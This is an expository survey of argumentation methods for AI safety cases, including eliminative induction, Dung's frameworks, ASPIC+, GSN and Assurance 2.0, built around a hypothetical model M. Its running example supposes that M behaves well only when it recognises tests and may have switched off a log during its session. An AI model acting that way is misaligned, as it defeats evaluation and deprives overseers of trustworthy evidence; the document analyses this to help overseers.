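The developer looks for counterexamples to each claim, faults in each piece of evidence and exceptions to each inference. The developer must then show, by argument or further evidence, that each of these defeaters is false. Successful tests add no confidence until somebody names the doubt they remove. If 15,000 successful tests are enough to eliminate a doubt about the failure rate, another 15,000 add nothing. A developer who offered argument A on these terms would have to say which doubts the 1,000 tests eliminate. The tests would not eliminate the defeater "M can tell tests from real use".

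The method also yields a score, written i|n, where i is the number of doubts eliminated out of n identified. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein assess the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. Their evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguity and trial logs that show no user errors. They list six basic doubts and treat four as eliminated, including the possibility that the experts reviewed an old design, so the score is 4|6. The two open doubts are whether the users in the trial represented real users and whether the conditions matched real use.

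### When 9 of 10 is worse than 3 of 5

The first of two invented safety cases for M lists ten doubts. Nine are about record-keeping, such as a wrong date on a report or a damaged results file, and the developer eliminates all nine. The tenth is argument B, which nobody has an answer to, so the case scores 9|10.

The second case lists five doubts:

1. M met the test tasks in training.
2. Testers used an earlier version of M.
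3. M behaves differently when it recognises a test.
4. Only one person graded 20 of the 1,000 tasks.
5. No test was in Portuguese, which few of M's users speak.

The developer eliminates the first three doubts and leaves the other two open, for a score of 3|5. Any sensible overseer would prefer this case, because its open doubts could affect only a small part of the evidence or of M's use, while the open doubt in the first case could make all 1,000 results worthless. Counting only the open doubts would favor the worse case, which has one, over the better case, which has two.

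The second developer could also raise the score without doing more work. Suppose the tests came in four batches and the developer lists each of the first three doubts once per batch. The list then has twelve eliminated doubts instead of three, and the score rises from 3|5 to 12|14.

Goodenough and colleagues knew that the score depends on how the author divides up the argument. In one example, a test runs successfully through three of the four blocks of code in a small program. The test eliminates three doubts out of four if the author counts blocks, but one out of two if the author counts the possible paths through the program. They warn against comparing such scores directly and insist that i|n is not a fraction. In their later paper, they say that the open doubts matter most.

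Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, a NASA report, traces the trouble to a change in what the notation means. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used i|n for a rank. In his scheme, each field of research has an agreed list of tests, starting with those most likely to expose a false hypothesis. Each test includes all the earlier ones, so a higher rank always means better support among hypotheses that face the same list. The engineers dropped the ordering and counted the doubts instead. Graydon compares the doubt that testers used the wrong version of the software with the doubt that random memory errors corrupted the test report while someone was typing it. Each adds one to the count, though the second is almost absurd. He found no published study showing that such counts are a sound guide to confidence.

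An overseer can use the list of defeaters without the number. The person who must accept the remaining risk learns more from "nobody has ruled out that M recognises the tests" than from 9|10. But the list doesn't show how large the risk is, so it only partly meets the fourth demand of oversight.

### When the list is complete

Pollock's taxonomy classifies doubts and suggests where to look for them, but it provides no way to tell whether the search is complete. Goodenough and colleagues write a defeasible inference as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …" and explain that they include the dots because nobody ever knows all the exceptions. They compare the problem to hazard analysis, which is also unlikely to find every hazard. In practice, the developer stops when no further doubt seems credible, so the thoroughness of the list depends entirely on the developer's judgement. An engineer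 who had never heard of test awareness could leave it off the list, eliminate every doubt that was listed, and report a perfect score.

Other people can add defeaters to the list. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety cases about autonomous systems with machine-learning components, and held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters. They also suggest building a counter-case meant to refute the claim. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, reports a trial in which eight practitioners worked with a language model that proposed defeaters. About 23% of the defeaters came only from the practitioners and about 30% only from the model, so each missed many that the other found. We can't tell from these figures how many both missed.

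### Which arguments survive

Once the list exists, someone has to work out which arguments survive. This is easy in the running example, where A survives because nothing defeats D or E. It becomes hard when arguments defeat each other in circles. Pollock changed his method for handling these cases several times, as Prakken and Horty describe, but kept the same two kinds of defeater. In 1987 he proposed a calculation in rounds, in which an argument survives if it is undefeated from some round onwards. By 1994 he was comparing all the coherent ways of marking arguments as defeated or undefeated, and accepting only the arguments that are undefeated in every one. His main motive was to treat self-defeating arguments better, such as one that relies on a witness who says that he is unreliable.

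The 1994 and 1995 versions also had a difficulty with strength, because a defeater weaker than its target had no effect. A developer who rated B as slightly weaker than A could therefore have ignored B. Pollock later decided that a weak defeater can still reduce the support for a conclusion, and that several weak ones can sometimes defeat it together. This later view is much closer to what an overseer needs. However, Pollock was never sure that he had the details right, and he revised his account again in 2009.

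Pollock's first two accounts match systems that Dung devised independently. Dung proved that, if no argument defeats itself, the calculation in the 1987 account accepts exactly the same arguments as Dung's most cautious method. Jakobovits later proved a similar result for the 1994 account.

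## The case for abstract argumentation

Pollock kept revising his account of which arguments survive when they defeat one another. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, answered the same question much more simply by ignoring what the arguments are about. He used only a list of the arguments and a record of which ones attack which. He started from the proverb "The one who has the last word laughs best". On his account, an argument stands if every objection to it has an answer and the answers stand too.

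### Sets that can defend themselves

An argumentation framework is a set of arguments together with a set of ordered pairs (X, Y), each meaning that X attacks Y. It is easiest to picture as a diagram with a dot for each argument and an arrow for each attack. For any set S of arguments in the framework:

- S is *conflict-free* if no member of S attacks a member of S.
- S *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of S attacks the attacker.
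- S is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- S is a *complete extension* if it is admissible and contains every argument that it defends.
- S is the *grounded extension* if it is the smallest complete extension.
- S is a *preferred extension* if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.
- S is a *stable extension* if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it.

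Suppose the overseer has heard only A (M passed its tests, so it will behave well) and C (M switched off a log, so it won't). They attack each other because their conclusions are opposites. The set {A} is admissible, since A attacks its only attacker, and {C} is admissible for the same reason. The empty set is admissible too, because it has no members to defend. All three sets are complete, so the grounded extension is empty, and an overseer who relies on it accepts neither argument. {A} and {C} are both preferred and both stable. Somebody could defend either position without contradiction, so belonging to one preferred extension gives A little support.

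Every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension. Some frameworks have no stable extension.

### Computing the grounded extension

*An introduction to argumentation semantics* (Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, 2011) describes how to find the grounded extension by labelling each argument "in", "out" or "undecided".

1. Label "in" every argument that has no attackers.
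2. Label "out" every argument that an "in" argument attacks.
3. Label "in" every remaining argument whose attackers are all "out".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, then label the remaining arguments "undecided".

The grounded extension is the set of arguments with the label "in". In the running example, A and C attack each other, D attacks C, B attacks A, and E attacks B. The table shows the labels as each argument is added.

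| Arguments on record | In | Out | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | none | none | A, C |
| A, C, D | A, D | C | none |
| A, B, C, D | B, D | A, C | none |
| A, B, C, D, E | A, D, E | B, C | none |

In the second row, D has no attackers, so it is in. That puts C out, and because C was A's only attacker, A is in. Adding B, which has no attackers yet, puts A out. Adding E puts B out, so both of A's attackers are out and A is in again. Logicians call A's return reinstatement.

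Dung expresses the same calculation as a function F, where F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The empty set defends only arguments without attackers, so with all five arguments on record, F(∅) = {D, E}. Applying F to {D, E} gives {A, D, E}, because D attacks C and E attacks B. Applying F again changes nothing. The grounded extension is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged.

The result depends on which arguments are on record, not on the order in which they arrive. If the overseer hears A, B and C first, as in the original example, then B and C are in and A is out. The overseer concludes that M will behave badly, because B defeats A, the only argument against C. Once D and E are also on record, the labels match the last row of the table.

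An overseer who approves M only when A is in withholds approval when A is out or undecided, as the first demand of oversight requires. The choice between the four kinds of extension matters only when the grounded labelling leaves some argument undecided, because otherwise the grounded extension is also the only complete, preferred and stable one.

### One method for several logics

Dung showed that default logic is a special case of his theory. In his translation, an argument is a conclusion together with the justifications it relies on. It attacks any argument that relies on a justification its conclusion contradicts. Reiter's extensions correspond exactly to stable extensions. In the default version of the running example, this translation gives the same attacks as the diagram. Rule A relies on the tests being representative. Rule B concludes that they are not, so it attacks A. The fact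 that M behaved the same on disguised tests contradicts a justification of rule B, so it attacks B.

The translation lets an overseer keep the rules and change the standard for accepting conclusions. This helps with theories that have no extension in Reiter's sense. Dung's example is a theory with one rule that contradicts its own justification and one unrelated fact. Its translation has a preferred extension that contains the fact. Similarly, the findings about biological weapons would still be accepted despite the loop between the two teams' rules about monitoring.

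Dung uses an example from game theory to argue that a theory with no stable extension isn't necessarily faulty. His stable extensions match the solutions that von Neumann and Morgenstern defined for games in which players form coalitions. They believed that every such game had a solution, but Lucas later constructed a ten-person game without one, and Shubik pointed out that Lucas's games still model meaningful economic systems. Likewise, a safety case that contains a loop may accurately record a real conflict between two policies. Someone should resolve the conflict, but the overseer can use the rest of the case in the meantime.

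Dung's theory also covers logic programs and Pollock's 1987 account. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, add Nute's defeasible logic to the systems that researchers have translated into it. Different teams could therefore write their parts of a safety case in different systems, and a reviewer could still evaluate the whole with one procedure. Dung wrote this procedure as a logic program with two rules, under which an argument is acceptable if it is not defeated, and is defeated if an acceptable argument attacks it.

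### Finding the objection that decides

An overseer also needs to know why A is in. Baroni and colleagues start from the principle that every acceptance or rejection should have an explanation, and the labels supply one. If A is out, at least one of its attackers is in, and the overseer can name it. If A is in, all its attackers are out, and the overseer can name the argument that defeated each one.

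Prakken presents this kind of explanation as a game between a proponent and an opponent. The proponent opens with the argument in dispute. The opponent replies with any argument that attacks the proponent's last move. The proponent must then reply with an argument that attacks the opponent's last move but is not attacked by it, and may not repeat an argument. A player who cannot move loses. An argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when the proponent can win however the opponent plays.

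If the proponent opens with A, the opponent can reply with B or C. The proponent answers B with E and C with D, and no argument on record answers D or E. This is the full justification for accepting A, and a non-specialist can check it against the diagram.

The proponent must be able to win however the opponent plays. Prakken gives an example of an argument with two attackers, only one of which the proponent can answer. If the opponent chooses that attacker, the proponent wins, but the opponent could have won by choosing the other. Similarly, a developer who publishes a thorough reply to one objection and leaves another unanswered has shown only that they can win if the opponent raises the first. The reviewer therefore has to check that every objection has a reply.

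A reviewer can also delete an argument and repeat the labelling. Without E, A is out because B defeats it. Without D, A and C are deadlocked again and A is undecided. Approval therefore depends on both D and E, so the reviewer should spend their limited time checking whether a software fault stopped the log and whether M recognised the disguised tests. With hundreds of arguments, the reviewer would need software to repeat the labelling, but the result for any one claim would still be a list of objections and replies. This is the best reason for an overseer to want Dung's theory, since people have to be able to check a case in time.

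### Where the attacks come from

Dung's theory applies to coalition games as well as to arguments because it leaves out what the arguments are about. It therefore provides no way to check that the diagram is right. If a developer leaves out the arrow from B to A, the labelling puts A in even without E. Baroni and colleagues warn that treating the abstract theory as self-sufficient is an oversimplification. Someone must construct the arguments and work out which attack which, and afterwards someone must work out which conclusions to accept.

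A single attack can change the result. So far D has attacked C but not the reverse, on the assumption that the software fault removes the significance of the stopped log. But D and C could also be rival explanations of the same event. The log stopped during M's session, which is some reason to think that M stopped it and so to doubt D. In that case C also attacks D. E is still in and B is still out, but A, C and D are all undecided, and M does not get approval. Nobody can tell which diagram is correct without reading the arguments that the letters stand for.

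ASPIC+, a framework that grew out of a European research project, provides the missing structure. In Prakken's account, the author of a case supplies premises and two kinds of rule. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion if its conditions hold, as definitions and mathematical proofs do. A defeasible rule gives only presumptive support. An argument starts from premises and applies rules one after another, so it can have intermediate conclusions. Argument C might run as follows:

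- Premise: the log stopped during M's session.
- Defeasible step: so M switched it off.
- Defeasible step: so M will not behave well.

An attack must target a specific part of the argument. It can undermine a premise, undercut a defeasible step, or rebut the conclusion of such a step, even if that conclusion is an intermediate one. Nobody can attack a strict step, because anyone who accepts its conditions has to accept its conclusion. Premises that the author has entered as axioms are also immune.

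This structure makes the disagreement about D specific. If D shows only that the logging software was failing at random that day, it undercuts the step from "the log stopped" to "M switched it off", and C cannot attack D in return. If D is evidence that a fault stopped this log, it rebuts the intermediate conclusion, and C can rebut D in return. A reviewer can ask the developer which of these the evidence supports. A developer might also hide a weakness by entering a doubtful step as a strict rule or a doubtful premise as an axiom, which would protect it from every attack, so reviewers should check those entries first.

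### Weakest links and last links

ASPIC+ lets an overseer rank arguments by strength, for example when one side of a dispute seems to have better evidence. A rebutting or undermining attack fails if its target is stronger than the attacker, but an undercutting attack succeeds whatever the ranking. A developer therefore could not neutralise B, an undercutting attack, by rating it weaker than A, though Pollock's theory of the mid-1990s allowed this. The developer could still neutralise C in this way, because C is a rebuttal.

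The ranking of whole arguments usually comes from a ranking of their parts, by one of two common principles. The weakest-link principle ranks an argument by its weakest defeasible rule or non-axiom premise. The last-link principle ranks it by the last defeasible rules it uses, or by its premises if it uses no defeasible rules.

The two principles can lead to opposite verdicts on M. Suppose everyone accepts the premises of A and C. C's first inference, from a stopped log to M having stopped it, is weak, because logs stop for many reasons. Its last inference, from switching off a log to future bad behaviour, is strong. A's only inference, from tests to use, is in between. On the weakest-link principle, C is weaker than A, so A defeats C and the overseer can accept A without hearing D. On the last-link principle, C is stronger than A, so C defeats A and the overseer has to hear D before approving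 M.

The weakest-link principle is more sensible as an account of what to believe, since a strong last step cannot repair a weak early one. But here it would let an overseer dismiss a possible act of sabotage without investigating it. Choosing the last-link principle because it gives the cautious answer here would be a poor solution, since in another case the reassuring argument might have the stronger last step. An explicit rule that no reassuring argument outranks a credible warning would be better.

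### Accepting that John is married and a bachelor

Adding structure to arguments can introduce a different fault, where each attack looks right but the accepted conclusions cannot all be true together. Caminada and Amgoud (2007) give an example in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*. John wears something that looks like a wedding ring, so by a defeasible rule he is married. He often stays out late with his friends, so by another defeasible rule he is a bachelor. By two strict rules, a married man has a wife and a bachelor does not.

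In the early version of ASPIC, the argument that John has a wife and the argument that he has none attack each other, so both are undecided. Nothing attacks the shorter arguments that he is married and that he is a bachelor, because neither conclusion is literally the negation of the other. The grounded extension therefore contains both, and the system outputs that John is a married bachelor while leaving undecided whether he has a wife. Caminada and Amgoud found the same fault in Nute's defeasible logic.

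They propose three conditions that any such system should meet:

- *Direct consistency*: the accepted conclusions never include both a statement and its negation.
- *Closure*: anything that follows from the accepted conclusions by strict rules is itself an accepted conclusion.
- *Indirect consistency*: no contradiction follows from the accepted conclusions by strict rules.

A system that meets the first two also meets the third. The early ASPIC system met only direct consistency. It did not accept that John has a wife, although this follows strictly from his being married. A reader who drew the strict consequences would reach a contradiction.

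A safety case could go wrong in the same way. Suppose one team infers from a configuration file that M runs in a sealed environment, while another infers from network traffic that M runs in an open one. By definition, a model can contact outside servers from an open environment but not from a sealed one. A system with John's problem would accept both teams' findings and leave undecided whether M can contact outside servers. An overseer who read only the finding about the sealed environment would be badly misled.

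Other systems avoided the problem with John but failed on larger examples. In Prakken and Sartor's system, two defeasible conclusions could each be acceptable even though together they contradicted an established fact. García and Simari's system handled that example but failed on one where four conclusions jointly contradicted a fact. Safety cases are especially prone to such conflicts, because several teams can each report something plausible even when the reports cannot all be true.

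Caminada and Amgoud's repair is to add the contrapositive of every strict rule. For example, the rule that a married man has a wife gives the rule that a man without a wife is not married. The argument that John is a bachelor now extends to the conclusion that he is not married, which attacks the argument that he is. Likewise, the argument that he is married extends to the conclusion that he is not a bachelor. Both claims are therefore undecided, and the overseer accepts only that John wears a ring and stays out late. This repair is enough for the grounded extension. For preferred and complete extensions, the system must also forbid rebuttals of conclusions that come from strict steps, as ASPIC+ does.

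Caminada and Amgoud warn against adding every strict rule that classical logic permits, because two arguments that contradict each other could then combine to attack any unrelated finding. Developers of safety-case software have to include enough strict rules to expose real conflicts, while leaving out those that let conflicts spread.

### Earlier uses in safety engineering

Researchers connected these ideas with safety engineering before anyone wrote safety cases for frontier AI. Carbogim's *A General Architecture for a Formal Argumentation Framework*, written at Edinburgh, extends an abstract framework by Kowalski and Toni to describe how a dispute changes over time. It demonstrates the extension on an example from a standard safety engineering text.

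Other work started from the diagrams that engineers already used. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), each claim is a box, connected by arrows to the narrower claims and evidence that support it. Takai and Kido (2014), in *A Supplemental Notation of GSN Aiming for Dealing with Changes*, proposed a GSN-based notation for recording how a change to a system challenges an established safety case. Their case study suggested that the notation makes such changes easier to manage.

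Version 3 of the GSN standard, the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), includes a "dialectic extension" for objections. A reviewer can draw a dashed arrow from a counter-argument or a piece of counter-evidence to any part of the diagram, including the link between a claim and its support. A cross marks whatever the objection defeats. Someone can then challenge the objection, and if they succeed, the cross is removed. An engineer could draw B's attack on A and E's reply in this notation without knowing Dung's work.

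In the standard's worked example, drawing a challenge defeats its target until someone counters the challenge. This agrees with Dung's labelling and suits a cautious overseer. The standard also allows a process in which a challenge only raises a doubt to resolve later. A finished diagram may even contain defeaters that represent doubts its authors have decided to accept. An overseer who receives a GSN diagram therefore needs to know which process its authors followed.

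GSN differs most from Dung's theory in what happens after a defeat. The standard lets experts judge whether defeating one claim also defeats the claims above it, and suggests recording their reasons in an accompanying text. In one of its examples, a challenge defeats the reasoning that connects a claim to all its support. The experts judge that the claim is still true, and note that the final version must deal with its lack of support. In ASPIC+, the claim could be accepted only if another argument for it survived. In its review of Anthropic's Risk Report, METR also kept a claim after rejecting the support for it, but named the other evidence it relied on. An overseer should require anyone who keeps a claim after its support is defeated to name their other evidence too.

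Judgement does have an advantage over Dung's labels, which cannot record that a claim has become weaker. An overseer who has to accept the remaining risk would want to know this. In another of the standard's examples, a claim rests on three supports, such as an argument about the product, an argument about the process that produced it, and evidence from the field. A challenge defeats one support, and the experts decide that the claim survives but is weaker. In ASPIC+, the author would first have to specify whether the supports form one argument that needs all three or three separate arguments. The claim would fall if they formed one argument, but if they were separate it would keep its label, even with only one support left.

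## The case for deductive arguments

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, thinks the developer should resolve every objection before submitting a safety case, so an overseer should not need Dung's labels. He also thinks each step of reasoning in the finished case should be deductive. He and Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, turned this view into a method called Assurance 2.0. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), allows weaker steps only "if absolutely necessary".

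### Closing the gaps

Most methods for writing safety cases allow a step if its subclaims strongly suggest the claim above them. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, objects that such a step leaves a gap that a defeater could fill, and that the developer doesn't have to say how large the gap is. For example, safe wheels, a safe rudder and safe wings suggest a safe aircraft, but the aircraft could still be dangerous because of how its parts work together.

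The developer can close a gap by finding the missing condition and adding it as another claim. Suppose a system must respond within 10 milliseconds, and its three parts take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. The system meets the limit if the mechanism that connects the parts adds no more than 1 millisecond. Once the case includes that condition, anyone who accepts it and the claims about the parts has to accept the claim about the system. Assurance 2.0 calls such a condition a side-claim.

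The uncertainty is then all in the evidence. Tests and reviews never prove a claim about a real system, so people have to judge whether they are strong enough to treat the claim as a premise, sometimes with the help of probabilities. Everything above the premises follows deductively. Argument A becomes:

- Claim: M behaved well in 1,000 test tasks.
- Side-claim: M behaves in use as it behaved in the tests.
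- Conclusion: M will behave well in use.

In the default version of A, the overseer could assume the tests were representative unless something contradicted that. Here the developer has to support that claim like any other.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, also ask developers to state separately what they measured and what they infer from it. Their example is the US Army Air Force in the Second World War, which wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Damaged planes that returned had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engine. These figures did not show that the fuselage most needed armour, because planes with heavy engine damage had not survived to be counted. The statistician Abraham Wald realised this and advised putting the armour where there were no holes. In M's case, a careful statement of the measurement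 would be "M behaved well in 1,000 tasks that it may have recognised as tests", which is less than the overseer wants to know.

### Indefeasible belief

Rushby takes his standard for a finished case from epistemology. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. Bertrand Russell's stopped clock is a counterexample. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and correctly believes that it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and justified, yet she doesn't seem to know the time. A safety case can also be right by luck. If M recognised all 1,000 tests but happens to behave well in use too, argument A has a true conclusion that the tests did little to support.

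One repair is to require the belief to be indefeasible, meaning it has no defeaters, even ones the believer has never heard of. Alice's belief fails this requirement because she would lose her justification if she learned that the clock had stopped.

This version is too strict, as the case of Tom Grabit shows. A witness sees someone who looks just like Tom steal a library book, and concludes that Tom stole it. Tom's mother says that he is away and that his identical twin is in the library, but she has dementia and there is no twin. Tom did steal the book, and the witness is unaware of both her statement and her dementia. Her statement is a defeater, but it shouldn't count, because her dementia defeats it in turn. The stopped log has the same structure, with C corresponding to the mother's statement and D to her dementia. Philosophers can amend the definition to require that there be no *undefeated*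 defeaters, but this leads to a regress, because whatever defeats a defeater may have defeaters of its own.

Rushby leaves the regress to philosophers and adopts a practical standard, under which a case is indefeasible if the people responsible for it cannot imagine new information that would make them withdraw it. Critics worry that this standard invites endless objections from reviewers. He expects the opposite, because a case that meets the standard already contains answers to any credible objection, so its developers can quickly dismiss frivolous ones.

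### Graduated and noetic defeat

Rushby distinguishes incomplete evidence from fundamentally flawed evidence. This is his reply to the objection that tests can always be defeated because they only sample a system's behaviour. He calls the weakness of incomplete evidence graduated defeat. A developer can reduce it by running more tests or by adding evidence with different limits. For ordinary software, that might be static analysis, which examines every possible run of a program but only for certain properties.

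Noetic defeat undermines the whole basis of the evidence. If testers use a faulty method to tell success from failure, or test a different version of the system from the one in use, their results are worthless however many tests they run. Rushby requires developers to manage graduated defeaters and to eliminate noetic ones.

The number of tasks behind argument A is a graduated weakness. Argument B is noetic, because if M behaves well only when it recognises a test, another 99,000 tests of the same kind would be no more informative than the first 1,000. An overseer who knows the difference can decline more tests when they would not help. But graduated weaknesses are harder to manage in a neural network than in ordinary software, where a tester can report what share of the program's branches the tests ran. The overseer has no comparable figure for how much of M's possible behaviour the 1,000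 tasks covered.

### Unfinished business

In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) sees no role for defeasible logics in evaluating safety cases. He imagines a reviewer who objects to the premise "all men are mortal" because he owns a CD called "The Immortal James Brown". In classical logic, the objection contradicts the premise, and anything follows from a contradiction. A defeasible logic could prefer the more specific statement, so that James Brown is immortal but Socrates is still mortal. Rushby would instead have someone check the objection, which is false because James Brown is dead.

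He grants that such logics are probably useful to a robot whose sensors disagree, or to an emergency doctor waiting for test results, since both have to act on conflicting information. But he thinks that people who find a conflict in a safety case have a duty to resolve it, and should not use a logic to calculate a reasonable conclusion in the meantime. He accepts that defeasible logic might help people explore the consequences of an objection while they investigate it.

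Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) apply this view to their software in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, and quote a colleague's remark that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". An active defeater marks part of the case as unfinished, and nobody weighs it against the claim it challenges. If the developer refutes the defeater, it remains as commentary. If the defeater is right, the developer has to change the argument, and perhaps the system.

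This approach suits the decision to release M, because the overseer can refuse approval until the developer has finished the case. It is less helpful after release. If a log stops during a customer's session, the overseer, much like the emergency doctor, has to decide before anyone knows the cause whether to suspend M. Learning that the case is now unfinished does not settle that decision unless everyone agreed beforehand to suspend M in that situation.

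### True, false and unsupported

Assurance 2.0 gives each claim one of three values and passes the values upwards from the evidence to the top claim. The main rules are:

- A claim that reports a measurement is true if the evidence for it is present.
- An assumption is true if the developer has marked it as one and justified it.
- A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported.
- A claim that rests on other claims is true if they are all true, and otherwise unsupported.
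- A claim that a defeater challenges is unsupported, unless the defeater is false, in which case the defeater has no effect.

A claim can become false in two ways. Evidence may contradict it, as when tests reveal failures, or it may have an *exact* defeater, which states the claim's negation. An exact defeater is true if and only if the claim is false. Exact defeaters also let developers use eliminative argumentation within Assurance 2.0.

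A false premise does not normally make the conclusion false. If the tests are unrepresentative, M may still behave well in use, so the conclusion of A becomes unsupported rather than false. Pollock's account of undercutting defeaters gives the same result.

Suppose the developer enters as an assumption A's side-claim that M behaves in use as it did in the tests. B challenges that assumption, C challenges A's conclusion, D challenges C, and E challenges B. The table shows the value of the conclusion, "M will behave well in use".

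| Arguments on record | If D and E are ordinary defeaters | If D and E are exact defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| A | True | True |
| A, B | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| A, B, C | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| A, B, C, D | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| A, B, C, D, E | Unsupported | True |

The overseer never concludes that M will behave badly, as they would under Dung's labelling with only A, B and C on record. A more important difference is in the last row. An ordinary defeater can only make its target unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still blocks the claim it challenges. So if D and E only cast doubt on C and B, M does not get approval. Elsewhere in their report, Bloomfield and colleagues write as if any well-supported answer refutes a defeater, but under their rules an answer that is only an ordinary defeater does not.

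The developer therefore has to prove more than under Dung's theory. For D, the developer would need to show that M did not stop this log, and evidence that the logging software was failing at random that day would not be enough. For E, the developer would have to restate B as "M behaves worse when it does not recognise a test" and then establish the opposite, which includes showing that M did not recognise the disguised tests. This strict form of the demand that doubt should block approval seems right for a case that depends on two replies.

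One drawback of exact defeaters is that the software ignores any supporting argument already attached to their target. Bloomfield and colleagues intend this to help people explore a case without undoing earlier work. But if somebody had attached records suggesting that M did stop the log, adding D would make the software ignore them. The diagram indicates when this happens, so a reviewer should look for it.

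Developers can also accept a defeater as a residual doubt, and the software then counts it as false. Bloomfield and Rushby allow this only if the risk is below a threshold. The risk depends on both the chance that the developer has misjudged the doubt and the worst consequences of the doubt. Small doubts can add up, so ten of one kind might be acceptable but not a hundred. Argument B should not qualify, because it could make all the test evidence worthless. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to a frontier AI case, the top claim likewise has no support until the team has dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

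### Proof that a defeater is false

The 2024 report also translates these rules into answer set programming, the form of logic programming that Chen and colleagues used to compute Reiter's extensions. In the program below, ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and a minus sign means "it is false that". The letters b to e stand for the claims in arguments B to E, where D and E are exact defeaters.

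```
representative :- -b
good :- passed, representative, -c
-b :- e
-c :- d
```

The second line means that M will behave well if it passed the tests, the tests are representative, and C is false. A default rule would have "not c" in place of "-c". In this language, "not c" holds whenever the program cannot prove c, whereas "-c" holds only if the program can prove c false. If nobody finds out why the log stopped, "not c" holds but "-c" does not. The default rule would therefore let the overseer approve M, but the Assurance 2.0 rule would not.

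When Bloomfield and colleagues wrote the report, their main tool did not yet support reasoning with false claims, although a plugin could export cases to the solver s(CASP). The August 2025 revision of *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* describes another plugin that uses the three-valued method to check cases with defeaters.

The main tool still cannot detect contradictions by itself, because it does not interpret the wording of claims. The two teams' conflicting findings about whether M runs in a sealed environment could both count as true until somebody attached a defeater. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes using the solver s(CASP) to analyse what claims mean. In related experiments, language models translated claims into a structured form that such a solver can check.

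### The presumption in the tool

Assurance 2.0 also has a default, because its software treats every step of the argument as sound until someone attaches a defeater. If nobody has attached C, the translation leaves out "-c", and the second line of the program becomes "good :- passed, representative". The overseer then presumes there is no objection, much as in default logic.

Bloomfield and colleagues chose this over a box for reviewers to tick because a defeater can record the reason for a doubt. They still expect developers to justify each step in writing and evaluators to confirm the justification. But the software gives the same result for a case nobody has read as for one experts have examined and accepted. It would also give a good result to a developer who knew of an objection and didn't record it. An overseer could reduce this risk by reading the defeaters and requiring a named reviewer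 to sign off each step.

### Provisos without end

The main objection to deductive safety cases comes from the philosophy of science. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, but only if nothing rigid encases it, nobody is hammering one end flat, and so on. The philosopher Carl Hempel argued that such provisos raise a problem for how scientists understand and test their theories. If nobody can complete the list of provisos, no finite set of conditions is enough to deduce from the law how much the bar will lengthen. Similarly, a developer making a safety argument may always have left out a condition. Other philosophers reject Hempel's argument, but a developer still has to know when to stop adding conditions.

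Rushby replies that the developer should claim explicitly that the list is complete and support the claim with evidence. Engineers already do this when they argue that a system is safe if they have dealt with all its hazards, and add a side-claim that they have found them all. Their evidence for the side-claim is the method they used to search, how carefully they applied it, and how well it has worked in the past. Rushby concedes that nobody can be certain of having found everything. But he prefers a developer who says "this is where we make our stand" to one who says that there may be other conditions, because reviewers know what to attack when the claim is explicit.

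The reply still relies on defeasible reasoning. The inference "We searched carefully, so we found everything" can be undermined if someone finds a condition that the search missed. Rushby puts that inference in one visible place and makes the developer responsible for it. This improves on a default rule, whose author never has to argue that its justification covers every exception. But it is useful only if the developer can find good evidence that the list is complete.

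### Is there evidence of completeness for a neural network?

Aviation has established methods for checking that such a list is complete. Rushby reports that no civil aircraft has suffered a catastrophic failure attributed to software that met the strictest level of the industry's guidelines. He thinks the Boeing 737 Max crashes are not exceptions because, as far as anyone knows, the software did what its requirements specified. The flaws were in the requirements, and he blames Boeing for not applying the process for checking them. An established method therefore gives little assurance that a list is complete unless people apply it diligently.

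For M, the side-claim would be that the developer has identified every condition under which M might behave differently in use than in the tests. Each of Rushby's three kinds of evidence is weak for this claim. There is no standard method of searching for such conditions. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, observe that searches for defeaters are unstructured even for software in general. They sorted real examples into seven broad categories, which could make a search more systematic but cannot show that it is complete. Diligence is hard to judge without an agreed method. In Viger's trial, for instance, the practitioners and the language model each missed many defeaters the other found.

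The historical record is also short and contains surprises. Before Betley and colleagues published their results, a developer listing the risks of fine-tuning a model on insecure code might well have left out misalignment on unrelated tasks. Outside reviews, such as the review of Google DeepMind's scheming case, could build a better record, but developers keep replacing the models it would describe.

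Rushby himself concludes that assurance depends on considering every possible contingency, so people must be able to know and list the possibilities. He says one challenge to this is software with an opaque internal structure, such as the product of machine learning. A developer can list the accounts that M has passwords for and the servers it can contact, but not the circumstances that might change how it behaves. A developer who applied Assurance 2.0 honestly would therefore leave the claim "M will behave well in use" unsupported.

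### Guards around the model

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) accept this result and recommend changing the claim. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they call the alignment of opaque models "an intractable problem" and urge developers to build systems that use AI safely. Developers of such a system treat the model as an untrusted component. Separate mechanisms check its outputs while it runs, and several layers of protection prevent a single failure from causing an accident. The safety case covers the whole system in a particular use.

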